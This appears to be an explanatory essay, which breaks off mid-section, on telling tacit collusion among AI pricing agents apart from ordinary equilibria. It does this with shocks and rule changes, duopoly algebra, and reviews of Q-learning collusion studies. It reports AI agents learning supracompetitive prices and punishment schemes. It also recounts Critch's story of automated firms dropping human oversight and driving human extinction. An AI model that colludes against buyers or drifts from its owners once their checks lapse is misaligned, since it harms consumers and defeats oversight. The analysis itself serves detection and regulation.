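# Testing for collective goal pursuit in interacting AI systems with state shocks and rule changes

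## What the test claims and where the idea comes from

Companies increasingly let AI systems interact with one another to set prices against rivals' software, bid, trade and divide up work. A population of these systems can settle into a harmful pattern that no developer intended, and outside observers may struggle to tell why it lasts. The rules may leave each system with no better option, or the population as a whole may behave like a single agent with that pattern as its goal. One proposed way to distinguish these explanations is to disturb the population twice, once by knocking it out of its current state and once by changing its rules, and compare the results.

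In a hypothetical market, five online shops sell the same kettle, and each uses a software agent to set its price and maximise its profit. If the firms each chose a profit-maximising price once, independently, the kettle would sell for about €30. It sells for €40, month after month. A price above that single-round, independent level is called supracompetitive. The regulator has found no messages between the agents and knows only that they check one another's prices every few minutes. It is considering a rule that would allow each shop one price change a week, and it wants to know whether the rule would bring the price down.

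That depends on what keeps the price at €40. It might be the fast checking. A shop that cuts to €38 gains customers for a few minutes, then the other four match the cut and all five earn less than before, so no agent has a reason to cut. Under the weekly rule, the same cut would bring in a week of extra sales, so cutting would be profitable and the price should fall.

Now suppose that the five agents are collectively organised around the high price in a way that their separate aims do not explain. This would be collective goal pursuit. If the regulator blocks one way of keeping the price up, the group should turn to another. For example, each agent might stop advertising in the regions where another shop sells most, so that even a week-long price cut would win hardly any customers. The kettle would still cost €40, and the regulator would have changed the rules of the market when it needed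 to deal with the agents.

The simple form of the test has two steps. The regulator first pays one shop to sell at €25 for a week, then stops paying. If the price drifts and never returns to €40, little was holding it there. If it does return, something was holding it there, and the regulator then changes the rule. The price should now settle at a different level if it depended on the old rules, but return to €40 by some new means if the group is pursuing it. In the second case, the agents may start using those means before the new rule affects prices.

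### The terms, with a marble and a commuter

An equilibrium is a state that the system's own dynamics leave unchanged. A marble resting at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium, and so is one balanced on top of an upturned bowl. Only the marble inside the bowl comes back after a small push, which makes its equilibrium stable. In the kettle market, the loss a shop takes if it changes its price alone acts like the sides of the bowl.

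An attractor is a state or cycle that a system settles into, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. If a lake is the attractor, its basin is the catchment area, because rain that falls anywhere in it ends up in the lake. The regular swing of a pendulum clock is an attractor that is a cycle, and it resumes after someone bumps the case. A system may have several basins, so a large enough shock can make it settle into a different attractor even if its rules haven't changed.

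A state shock is a temporary change to current values, such as one week's price, that leaves the rules unchanged. Flicking the marble is a state shock, and its roll back to the bottom of the bowl is a restoring response. A rule change is a lasting change to parameters, payoffs, permitted actions or the effects of actions. Hammering the bowl into a new shape is a rule change, and the marble then comes to rest at the new lowest point. Settling at a different outcome after a rule change is called relocation.

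Re-routing is reaching the same outcome as before in a different way after a rule change. For example, a commuter whose bridge has closed takes the ferry and still gets to work. An anticipatory counter-move is re-routing that begins before the new rule affects the outcome, as when the commuter books her ferry ticket before the bridge closes.

### Filings, frogs and Romeo

The contrast is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James wanted a way to tell intelligent behaviour from mechanical behaviour. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall is built between them, he climbs it. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles, which get stuck under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which searches until it finds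 its way down and round the brim.

His general statement nearly describes the test. When conditions change, inorganic matter reaches a different end each time, while an intelligent agent changes what it does and reaches the same end. Recent causal definitions of an agent try to make this contrast exact. The card and the wall are rule changes because they alter which movements lead where. Brushing a few filings aside would only be a state shock, and it wouldn't distinguish the filings from Romeo, since both would return just as readily.

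James also describes a frog experiment that makes the criterion look less secure than the Romeo example does. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. James adopts their criterion but declines to say whether they applied it soundly. A simpler reading is that the frog already had a second reflex, and using an existing backup can look just like searching for a new route.

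If you keep blowing bubbles under the jar, it fills with air, and any more air spills out under the rim and rises to the surface. In bulk, the air gets around the obstacle without searching for a way. James was thinking of single animals and could ignore this, but a test on populations has to account for it. The test also has to account for the possibility that each shop's agent, like Romeo, is pursuing its own goal and will look for a new way to make a profit once a rule closes the old one. We should therefore expect some re-routing in the kettle market whether or not the five agents share an aim.

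### Purpose as feedback

Fifty years later, engineers were building machines that corrected their own course. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to wartime work on an unsuccessful anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

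Its central idea is negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement aims at no particular final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues divide feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, and the cat's behaviour is the model for the anticipatory counter-move.

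Feedback is too weak a criterion for collective goals, though. In the kettle market, a price cut brings matching cuts, the cuts prove unprofitable, and the price drifts back up to €40. This loop corrects deviations, but five agents that each pursue only their own shop's profit could produce it. The essay also calls behaviour purposeful when it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and acknowledges that this phrase is vague.

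### One end, many routes

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to describe the pattern that all goal-directed systems share. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out their two core notions, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it moving toward the outcome. The stock example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on the current concentration.

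The marble in the bowl also seems to qualify as goal-directed, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and reviews the attempts to repair the definition. Nagel had added a requirement of "orthogonality", meaning roughly that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that this requirement was meant to exclude cases like the marble.

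The definition does not exclude enough systems. If it requires two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity acts on the bob while the air temperature changes the band's length. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob with a magnet underneath qualifies. If it requires the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other, it excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the blood. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to leave out value. That conclusion is little help to a regulator, because a cartel has a goal whether or not anything good comes of it.

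*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) gives a simpler answer. If barriers are put on the inside of the bowl, like the walls of a maze, the marble gets stuck on the way down. A rat in a maze with food at the centre takes another passage when someone blocks the one it was using. The marble only seemed persistent in the relevant sense because it had been tested with pushes and not with barriers. This is probably the best short argument for the test's second step. Barriers often distinguish the marble from the rat when pushes do not, although the air in James's jar is a warning that barriers are not always enough.

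Barriers can also hide a goal that a system is pursuing, because definitions in this tradition are based on a system's successes and some systems never reach their goals. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. The natural fix is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse did appear, but Tugby argues that the obvious ways of spelling this out either meet counterexamples or become empty. The kettle market raises the same problem in practice, since five agents that pursued the €40 price but lacked the means to restore it under the new rule would look exactly like an equilibrium that had moved.

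The way these definitions were tested is another reason to be careful about applying them to AI. Okasha points out that Nagel and his rival, the biologist Ernst Mayr, both assumed they already knew which things were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and checked their definitions against those judgments. Everyone agrees about the rat and the marble, but there is no agreed list of goal-directed markets to check a definition against.

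### Why the question arises for AI

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single human or machine is the cause. Critch attributes these outcomes to robust agent-agnostic processes, which involve many agents and tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The leader can change along the way without changing where the group ends up. Such processes need not be harmful, but the ones in Critch's stories are.

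In the main story, about a "production web", competing companies sell software that automates management, and nearly all firms adopt it because those that don't fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can operate without outside input. Roughly speaking, each firm maximises production in its own sector. The firms abandon human-run banks as too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can make a legal case that the firms do harm. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

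Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and so stay in business, and the ending is the same each time. Critch explains that competitive pressure works as a control loop, favouring faster production over slower regardless of who supplies it.

Critics commenting on the post asked why firms that served their shareholders would reach that outcome. They argued that such a firm would automate, trade and produce as hard as any other, then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted, presumably including breathable air. Competition requires firms to produce, but nothing inside them has to value production for its own sake. If something does, either an individual system is misaligned (it does not do what its owners want) or the group has acquired an aim that none of its members has, and the story does not explain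 how that would happen. The critics also thought the competitive pressure was weak. By one estimate, an owner who saved 95% of income in an economy that saved 99% would still hold about half of their original share after the economy had grown ten-thousandfold.

Critch replied that the boards fail to strike a bargain. Regular check-ins with the automated chief executive slow a company down, so each board gives them up to stay competitive, though it wishes the others would keep them. The critics answered that a system that drifts from its owners' wishes as soon as they stop checking was misaligned all along. They have a point about the individual systems. But the boards are also in an equilibrium, since none of them gains by slowing down alone, and this can be explained without a group-level aim.

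The outcome's persistence therefore fits both hypotheses. Critch advises against treating these processes as agents but, for readers who want to, informally defines such an agent as roughly a process that runs across several host agents and tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. An ordinary equilibrium can also survive such interference. If one kettle shop's pricing agent is replaced with another vendor's, the price may well return to €40, because the new agent faces the same incentives as the old one. To distinguish the hypotheses in the production web, someone would have to change the competition itself, for example with a tax that cancelled the advantage of speed. If competitive pressure was sustaining the outcome, boards would bring back their check-ins and automation would slow. If the web as a whole pursued production, output would keep growing by some other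 means, even at firms that now stood to gain by slowing down.

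## Write down what each hypothesis predicts

An investigator who disturbs a market before working out what each hypothesis predicts can fit almost any response to either one. Calculating the predicted outcomes beforehand is safer. A duopoly, a market with two sellers, is small enough to do this by hand.

Two firms sell an identical product. If they bring $Q$ units to market between them, the price is $P = 100 - Q$, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm chooses its own output and takes its rival's as given, which economists call Cournot competition. Firm one's profit is $(90 - q_1 - q_2)\,q_1$, and this is highest at $q_1 = (90 - q_2)/2$. The same holds for firm two with the subscripts swapped. Both conditions hold together only if each firm makes 30 units, so the price is 40 and each firm earns 900. (Prices in this market have no currency, to keep them apart from the kettles'.)

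### A shock and a rule change in one equation

Let $x$ stand for the state of a system, $r$ for its rules, and $x' = f(x, r)$ for how fast the state changes. At an equilibrium, written $\bar{x}$, $f(\bar{x}, r) = 0$. In the duopoly, $x$ is the pair of outputs and $r$ is a tax on each unit sold, zero for now. Suppose that each firm steadily closes the gap between what it makes and what it would be best off making:

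$$q_1' = \frac{90 - r - q_2}{2} - q_1, \qquad q_2' = \frac{90 - r - q_1}{2} - q_2$$

Whether a small state shock dies out depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial f/\partial x$. Raising one firm's output by one unit changes that output's rate of change by −1 and its rival's by −1/2. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are the rates at which displacements in particular directions grow or, if negative, shrink. The eigenvalue is −3/2 for a shock that moves both outputs equally in the same direction, and −1/2 for one that moves them equally in opposite directions. Both are negative, so the equilibrium is stable. Augustin Cournot reached the same conclusion about his own duopoly in the nineteenth century. The article *Cournot competition* quotes him, in translation, as saying that a producer who temporarily leaves the equilibrium "will be brought back to it".

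Say a shock pushes firm one's output up to 36, so that the price drops to 34. Two units of time later, the price is within 0.3 of its old level, but firm one still produces 2.2 units more than firm two. The price depends only on total output, which recovers at the fast rate, while the split between the firms recovers at the slow one. Medeiros (2023) describes the same pattern in ecological communities, whose recovery ends along the leading eigenvector, the slowest direction. An investigator watching only the price would think the market had settled and might change the rule too early.

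To find the effect of a rule change, differentiate $f(\bar{x}(r), r) = 0$ with respect to $r$ and rearrange:

$$\frac{d\bar{x}}{dr} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial r}$$

The last factor is the rule's initial push, and the inverse Jacobian converts it into the final displacement after everyone has reacted to each other. Each unit of tax lowers each firm's preferred output by 1/2. The push is the same for both firms, so the relevant eigenvalue is −3/2, and each firm's output falls by 1/3 per unit of tax. A tax of 12 therefore lowers each firm's output from 30 units to 26 and raises the price from 40 to 48. Pass-through, the share of the tax that reaches the buyer, is 2/3. The formula is exact here because the system is linear, but in a nonlinear system it holds only for small rule changes.

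### What the recovery says about the relocation

The Jacobian appears in both calculations, so we can learn something about a system's response to a new rule from its response to a shock. The economist Paul Samuelson called this the correspondence principle, and it is one of the main ideas of his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). With a single variable, stability means that $\partial f/\partial x$ is negative, so $d\bar{x}/dr$ has the same sign as $\partial f/\partial r$, and the equilibrium moves in the direction the rule change pushes it.

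With more variables, stability fixes the sign of the Jacobian's determinant, which is the denominator of every response. *The E-Correspondence Principle* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2003) extends this result to equilibria that people reach by learning from past data, even with a mistaken model, which makes it relevant to pricing software. But the sign of the numerator can still be ambiguous, and then stability alone doesn't determine the direction of the response. *Qualitative Economics and the Scope of the Correspondence Principle* (Quirk, Maybee and Bassett, 1968) finds that how much the principle can predict depends heavily on the pattern of interactions.

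One favourable pattern is a system in which every member has a positive effect on every other. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) shows that, if such a system is stable, the signs of the effects are enough to predict the direction of each response. If each kettle shop raises its price when another does, a cost increase for all five should raise all five prices. In the duopoly, one firm's expansion makes the other contract, and indirect effects partly offset direct ones. A tax of 12 on firm one alone cuts its output to 22, but firm two expands to 34, so the price rises only to 44.

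Ecologists run the same two experiments. In 1984 Bender, Case and Gilpin distinguished a pulse, such as a fire, from a press, such as a drought that doesn't end. A stable community returns to its original state after a pulse and shifts to a new one under a press. *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness* (Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by treating a press as a pulse repeated at every time step. Each pulse's effect fades while new pulses keep arriving, and the long-run shift is the sum of the effects that remain.

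The duopoly works the same way. The tax of 12 initially pushes each firm's output down at a rate of 6, and the firms' reactions push it back up at a rate of 3/2 per unit of shortfall. The two balance at a shortfall of 4. An investigator who has measured the recovery rate and knows the initial push can predict both the size and the direction of the relocation. If the price recovers from shocks at the expected rate but fails to reach 48 under the tax, the assumed $f$ is wrong somewhere. This result is more informative than "the price did not move much", but it doesn't show that anyone is pursuing a goal.

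The pulse that Jaggi and colleagues model displaces a community's state only by changing its transition rates for one step. In a market, paying a kettle shop to sell at €25 for a week is similar because the payment briefly changes the shop's incentives, and the clean state shock begins when the payment stops. Ecologists use "press" both for a lasting change to a species' growth rate and for holding its numbers at a new level, as *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations* explains. Holding one firm's output at 36 for good would be a rule change, because it restricts what that firm may do. The other firm would settle at 27 and the price at 37.

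All these predictions also assume that the market was at equilibrium before the test. Ecologists often skip that check. Grainger, Stark and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 highly cited tests of equilibrium-based theories in *The Equilibrium Conundrum*, and only nine had observed that their system, or some proxy for it, was at equilibrium. They recommend fitting a model to the earlier data and checking whether the latest value falls within the uncertainty around the estimated equilibrium. If the duopoly's price was already climbing by 1 a month, a price of 48 eight months after the tax would not be evidence for any of the hypotheses.

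### A group with a goal moves too

Now suppose the two firms choose their total output together to maximise joint profit, $(90 - r - Q)\,Q$. Without the tax, they make 45 units, sell them at 55 and earn 2,025 in total, compared with 1,800 when they act independently. With a tax of 12, their best total output is 39, which gives a price of 61 and a pass-through of 1/2. The group won't try to return to 55 after the rule change, contrary to what the simple form of the test predicts, because its goal is still joint profit and 55 maximised that only under the old rules.

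This is the main correction that the simple test needs, and it holds well beyond this example. An agent that maximises some objective $U(x, r)$ picks the state at which $\partial U/\partial x = 0$. Substitute that derivative for $f$ and the formula for relocation is the same as before. For a single variable it reads

$$\frac{d\bar{x}}{dr} = -\frac{\partial^2 U/\partial x\,\partial r}{\partial^2 U/\partial x^2}$$

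The denominator is negative at a proper maximum, as it is at a stable equilibrium. The outcome stays the same only if the numerator is zero, meaning that the new rule does not affect the marginal value of changing $x$. This is true of a group with a fixed target, such as one that tries to keep the price as close to 55 as possible whatever the tax. Such a group has no reason to change the price when the tax changes.

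Such a group would keep selling 45 units at 55. Its margin would fall to 33 and its total profit to 1,485, compared with a possible 1,521. The loss is only 36, or 2.4%, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. An unchanged price is therefore weak evidence after a modest tax. Two profit-maximising firms that found it inconvenient to change their prices would look the same, and so might agents running a learned pricing policy that nobody had retrained. With a tax of 30, holding the price at 55 would cost a quarter of the available profit, and inertia would be a less plausible explanation.

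A hypothesis that the group pursues a target also needs to specify the target variable. A group trying to keep its original margin of 45 over cost would raise the price to 67 after the tax of 12. A group trying to keep its original profit of 2,025 would fail at any price. If the investigator can choose the variable after seeing the data, prices of 55, 61 and 67 can all count as successful pursuit of some target.

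Even the independent firms pass if the choice is free enough. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asked when firms with separate selfish aims act as if a single agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective, and derived the conditions. This duopoly has such an objective, namely joint profit plus the product of the two outputs:

$$F = (90 - r - q_1 - q_2)(q_1 + q_2) + q_1 q_2$$

An agent maximising $F$ would choose 30 units for each firm, and 26 each after the tax. Neither firm wants $F$ to be large, but no experiment on outputs could distinguish two firms that each want their own profit from an agent that wants to maximise $F$. Slade also shows that equilibria that are not maxima of the fictitious function are generically unstable. So, where such a function exists, the equilibria that survive shocks tend to be the ones that maximise it and therefore look purposeful. The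 investigator has to name the goal variable before the test, and choose one whose predicted path differs from what the members' separate aims would produce.

### Separating conduct from costs

The difference between a pass-through of 2/3 and one of 1/2 looks like a handy way to find out whether firms act together. It depends on things a regulator may not know. Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, gives a general formula for pass-through:

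$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + (\varepsilon - m)\,\eta + m\,(1 - \xi)}$$

Here $m$ is an index of market power, equal to 0 under perfect competition, 1/2 for the independent duopoly and 1 for a monopoly. The elasticity of demand is $\varepsilon$, while $\eta$ measures how steeply marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises with output and $\xi$ measures the curvature of demand. With straight-line demand and constant marginal cost, $\xi$ and $\eta$ are both zero and the formula reduces to $1/(1 + m)$, which gives 2/3 for the duopoly and 1/2 for a monopoly. With constant marginal cost and $\xi = 1$, pass-through is 100% however the firms behave.

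If marginal cost rises with output, a tax may not distinguish independent firms from joint maximisers. Suppose the two firms are independent and each one's marginal cost is 10 plus its own output. They will make 22.5 units each and charge 55, and after a tax of 12 they will charge 61. Joint maximisers with a constant marginal cost of 10 would charge the same two prices. A general rise in demand doesn't separate the two cases either. If buyers will pay 12 more for every unit, both pairs will again raise their price to 61.

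*The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) shows how to separate market power from costs. Shifting a straight demand line up or down traces out the relation between price and quantity on the selling side, but this relation mixes the two. Bresnahan therefore rotates the line around the current equilibrium, so that buyers become more or less sensitive to price but still buy the same amount at the current price. Only sellers with market power have a reason to react, because what they gain from holding back output depends on how steep demand is. Bresnahan gives the price of a substitute product as an example of what could cause a rotation.

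In the duopoly, suppose the demand curve flattens from $P = 100 - Q$ to $P = 70 - Q/3$. Buyers still purchase 45 units at a price of 55, but they now respond three times as strongly to a price change. The four kinds of seller below all start at a price of 55.

| Sellers | Price after a tax of 12 | Price after the rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price-takers, marginal cost 10 plus total output | 61 | 55 |
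| Independent duopolists, marginal cost 10 plus own output | 61 | 50 |
| Joint-profit maximisers, constant cost of 10 | 61 | 40 |
| A group defending a price of 55 | 55 | 55 |

Neither experiment can distinguish all the hypotheses on its own. The tax identifies a group with a fixed price target but doesn't separate the other hypotheses from each other. The rotation does separate them, but it can't distinguish a fixed target from perfect competition.

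A change in the slope of demand can distinguish joint maximisers from price-takers only if the intercept changes too. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, correct a well-known generalisation of Bresnahan's result and show that such a rotation is both necessary and sufficient to identify conduct. Doubling the number of customers, for example, halves the slope but leaves the intercept at 100, so joint maximisers with a cost of 10 would still charge 55, and so would price-takers with a cost of 55. The proof assumes that the researcher observes everything that affects demand and cost, which no regulator does.

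The sellers may also be doing none of these things. In *Learning Firm Conduct*, Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024) studied marijuana retailers in Washington State between 2014 and 2017. They found that "Keystone" pricing, a rule of thumb that sets price at twice marginal cost, fitted better than a model in which each retailer sets its most profitable price given its rivals' prices. A seller following this rule passes on 200% of a unit tax, rather than 2/3 or 1/2. Dearing and colleagues also point out that regressing prices on taxes reveals conduct only in a narrow class of models. In other models, pass-through is a matrix of effects between products, and it changes with market conditions. The list of hypotheses should therefore include rules of thumb, and the investigator should work out each prediction from a demand model fitted to that market rather than rely on textbook fractions.

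### Equilibria that stay put

An ordinary equilibrium can leave the price unchanged, though the discussion so far has treated an unchanged price as the sign of a fixed target. The investigator needs to rule out this explanation before drawing any conclusion.

Sometimes the rule doesn't bind. If the independent firms charge 40 and the regulator caps the price at 45, nothing happens, because no firm wanted to charge more than 45 anyway. (A cap that does bind, and that sellers get around by adding fees, raises a different problem, about whose goal explains the fees.)

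A rule change can also reduce the firms' profits without changing the price. Suppose each independent firm has a constant cost of 10 per unit but can make at most 25 units. Both produce all they can, and the price is 50. With a tax of 12 per unit, each would still like to sell slightly more than 25, so output and price don't change, and pass-through is zero. The price would also return to 50 after a shock, so both halves of the simple test would wrongly identify the two firms as a group defending a price of 50. A larger tax would show that they aren't defending it, because once the tax exceeds 15 the firms no longer want to use their full capacity, and at 24 the price is 56.

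Offsetting effects are harder to spot. In the earlier example without capacity limits, suppose the regulator charges firm one 6 per unit and pays firm two 6 per unit. Firm one cuts its output from 30 to 24, firm two raises its output from 30 to 36, and the price stays at 40. This counts as re-routing, although neither firm cares whether the price is 40. Giordano and Altafini call this kind of zero long-run response perfect adaptation, and an ordinary dynamical system can produce it. Joint maximisers would move all production to the subsidised firm and lower their price from 55 to 52. Under this rule, the price therefore stays the same when the firms are independent and changes when they share a goal, the reverse of what the simple test predicts.

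*Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves that, in a fairly general setting, expected pass-through is unchanged when shops only use certain prices, such as those ending in 9. Some shops don't change their prices after a small tax, and others raise them by more than the tax. An investigator should therefore average over many products or use a larger tax, and shouldn't read much into one kettle that stays at €39.

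The last way a system can stay put is by having several equilibria, as a market can when firms compete repeatedly. Suppose that the two firms meet every period, and that each values next period's profit at $\delta$ times the same profit now. Each makes 22.5 units, which holds the price at 55, and each will return to 30 units permanently if the other ever cheats. Cooperating earns a firm 1,012.5 per period, while cheating earns it 1,139 once and 900 per period from then on. Cooperating is therefore an equilibrium if $\delta$ is at least about 0.53. Making 30 units each, at a price of 40, is an equilibrium for any $\delta$.

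A rule that forces firms to wait longer between moves lowers $\delta$, much as the weekly limit would for the kettle shops. If $\delta$ drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the price can stay at 55, since cheating is still unprofitable. If it drops to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain that price, and it may fall to 40. If the regulator then repeals the rule and $\delta$ returns to 0.9, the price can remain at 40, because neither firm gains by cutting its output alone. This dependence on the market's history as well as its current rules is called hysteresis. The investigator can look for it by applying a large shock under the new rule. A market with two basins may settle in the other one permanently, while a group pursuing 55 should return to that price whenever it can.

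If these firms coordinate on the most profitable price they can sustain, a tax of 12 moves their price from 55 to 61, exactly as it would for joint maximisers. But each firm cares only about its own profit and is deterred from undercutting by the threat of retaliation, so a price of 61 can't establish that the firms are pursuing a collective goal.

The table gives the predicted price for each case, assuming straight-line demand and a constant cost of 10. It includes the larger tax to distinguish firms at full capacity from a group with a fixed target.

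| What sets the price | Before | After a small, brief shock | Tax of 12 | Tax of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent firms | 40 | Returns to 40 | 48 | 56 |
| Independent firms, capacity 25 each | 50 | Returns to 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Selfish firms deterred by retaliation | 55 | Returns to 55, or falls to 40 if the shock sets off retaliation | 61 | 67 |
| Group maximising joint profit | 55 | Returns to 55 | 61 | 67 |
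| Group defending a margin of 45 | 55 | Returns to 55 | 67 | 79 |
| Group defending a price of 55 | 55 | Returns to 55 | 55 | 55 |

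## Shock the state and interpret the return

Every seller in that table can return to its old price after a small, brief shock. The shock is still worth applying before any rule change, because it shows whether anything holds the price in place. Economists have applied such shocks to pricing software many times, and they agree that prices usually return but disagree about why.

### The procedure

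The investigator lets the system run until its outcome stops changing or repeats in a regular cycle. They then hold one variable at a chosen value for one period, release it, and record what every member does until the system settles again. After the €25 week in the kettle market, they should track all five prices, since the average can recover before the individual prices do.

A single shock reveals little, so the investigator should apply several, varying the size, the direction and the shop that receives them. Price rises are especially useful because they give the other shops nothing to retaliate against. If one shop charges €45 for a week, the other four gain customers. If they cut their prices anyway, "punishing cheats" is at best an incomplete description of their behaviour.

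The investigator can also copy software agents and run the same week with and without the shock, and can switch off their learning. If the agents keep learning, the shock may change not only the state but also how they set prices.

The last part of the procedure is a null model, a version of the system that lacks the suspected feature and receives the same shocks. If prices return in 98% of trials with trained agents but also in 70% of trials with agents that have learned nothing, most of the returns can be explained without the suspected feature.

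### How a Q-learning agent sets prices

Most of the evidence concerns Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state it can be in and a column for each action it can take. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the total profit it will earn if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it knows how, with later profits discounted. After each period it updates the one entry it has just used:

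$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ controls how fast new experience replaces old. Early in training the agent mostly picks actions at random to gather experience. Later it nearly always picks the action with the highest entry in the current row. By the end it follows a fixed rule, called its policy, for turning states into actions.

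Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two such agents compete in a simulated duopoly. Each agent chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price for a single round was 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximised joint profit, was 1.925. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. After several hundred thousand periods or more, they typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

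### The forced price cut

High prices could mean that the agents had failed to notice a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues, like most economists, hold that collusion requires a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes low ones. To look for one, they forced one agent in each of 1,000 settled pairs to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the undercutting agent's overall profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish a deviation and then resume cooperation.

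They also considered whether a stable system was just rolling back to rest, and rejected this because, after small price cuts, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. A marble released partway up the side of a bowl doesn't climb higher before rolling down. This is a good argument for systems that change smoothly, but neighbouring rows of a pricing table can lead to very different prices. The agents may therefore pass through low prices on the way back only because of how the table's entries happened to turn out.

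*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a small example of how misleading the pattern can be. Two firms can each charge a high price or a low one. They earn 0.3375 each if both charge the high price and 0.2229 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180. Suppose both firms charge the high price unless firm one alone charged the low price last period, in which case both charge the low price.

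If an investigator forces firm one to undercut, both firms follow the familiar pattern of charging the low price in the next period and then returning to the high one. Firm one earns 0.3679 and then 0.2229 when it could have earned 0.3375 twice, so the cut is unprofitable unless the firm discounts the future very heavily ($\delta$ below about 0.27). But these policies are not a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain by changing its policy alone. Firm two could undercut in every period and earn 0.3679 each time, because firm one never reacts to it. Forcing firm two to undercut as well would have revealed this immediately.

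In the same paper's simulations of 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents in this two-price market, only about 43% of pairs ended with policies that formed an equilibrium with punishment, yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time. A price war also doesn't require an agent to watch its rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) found that agents can learn punishment schemes that are completely independent of the rival's actions, and called this self-punishment.

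### What the 2026 audit found

With 15 prices there are far too many possible pairs of policies to list, but any particular pair can be examined completely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the 2020 market, turned learning off and did so. They measured prices with a collusion index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The average across pairs was 0.668. (This index is based on prices, so it isn't directly comparable with the 70% to 90% profit figure.)

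The original result held up. After a forced undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from a starting level of about 1.78. Both prices then returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006 pairs (98.2%), after 4.7 periods on average. These counts also answer den Boer and colleagues' objection that the averages in the 2020 paper might hide many pairs with no such pattern.

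The next shock forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival's price fell to about 1.51 in 960 pairs, and then both prices returned just as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars. They also found that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from those too. These results count against the view that the agents are defending high profits, because they seem to return to whatever outcome they have settled on, good or bad.

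However, a reaction to price rises doesn't rule out punishment. Any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, can set off a "grim trigger", the permanent retaliation that sustained the price of 55 in the repeated duopoly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) made this point in *Algorithmic collusion*, in reply to Epivent and Lambin, although they found it puzzling that agents should learn such behaviour by trial and error. The audit therefore relies more on a different result.

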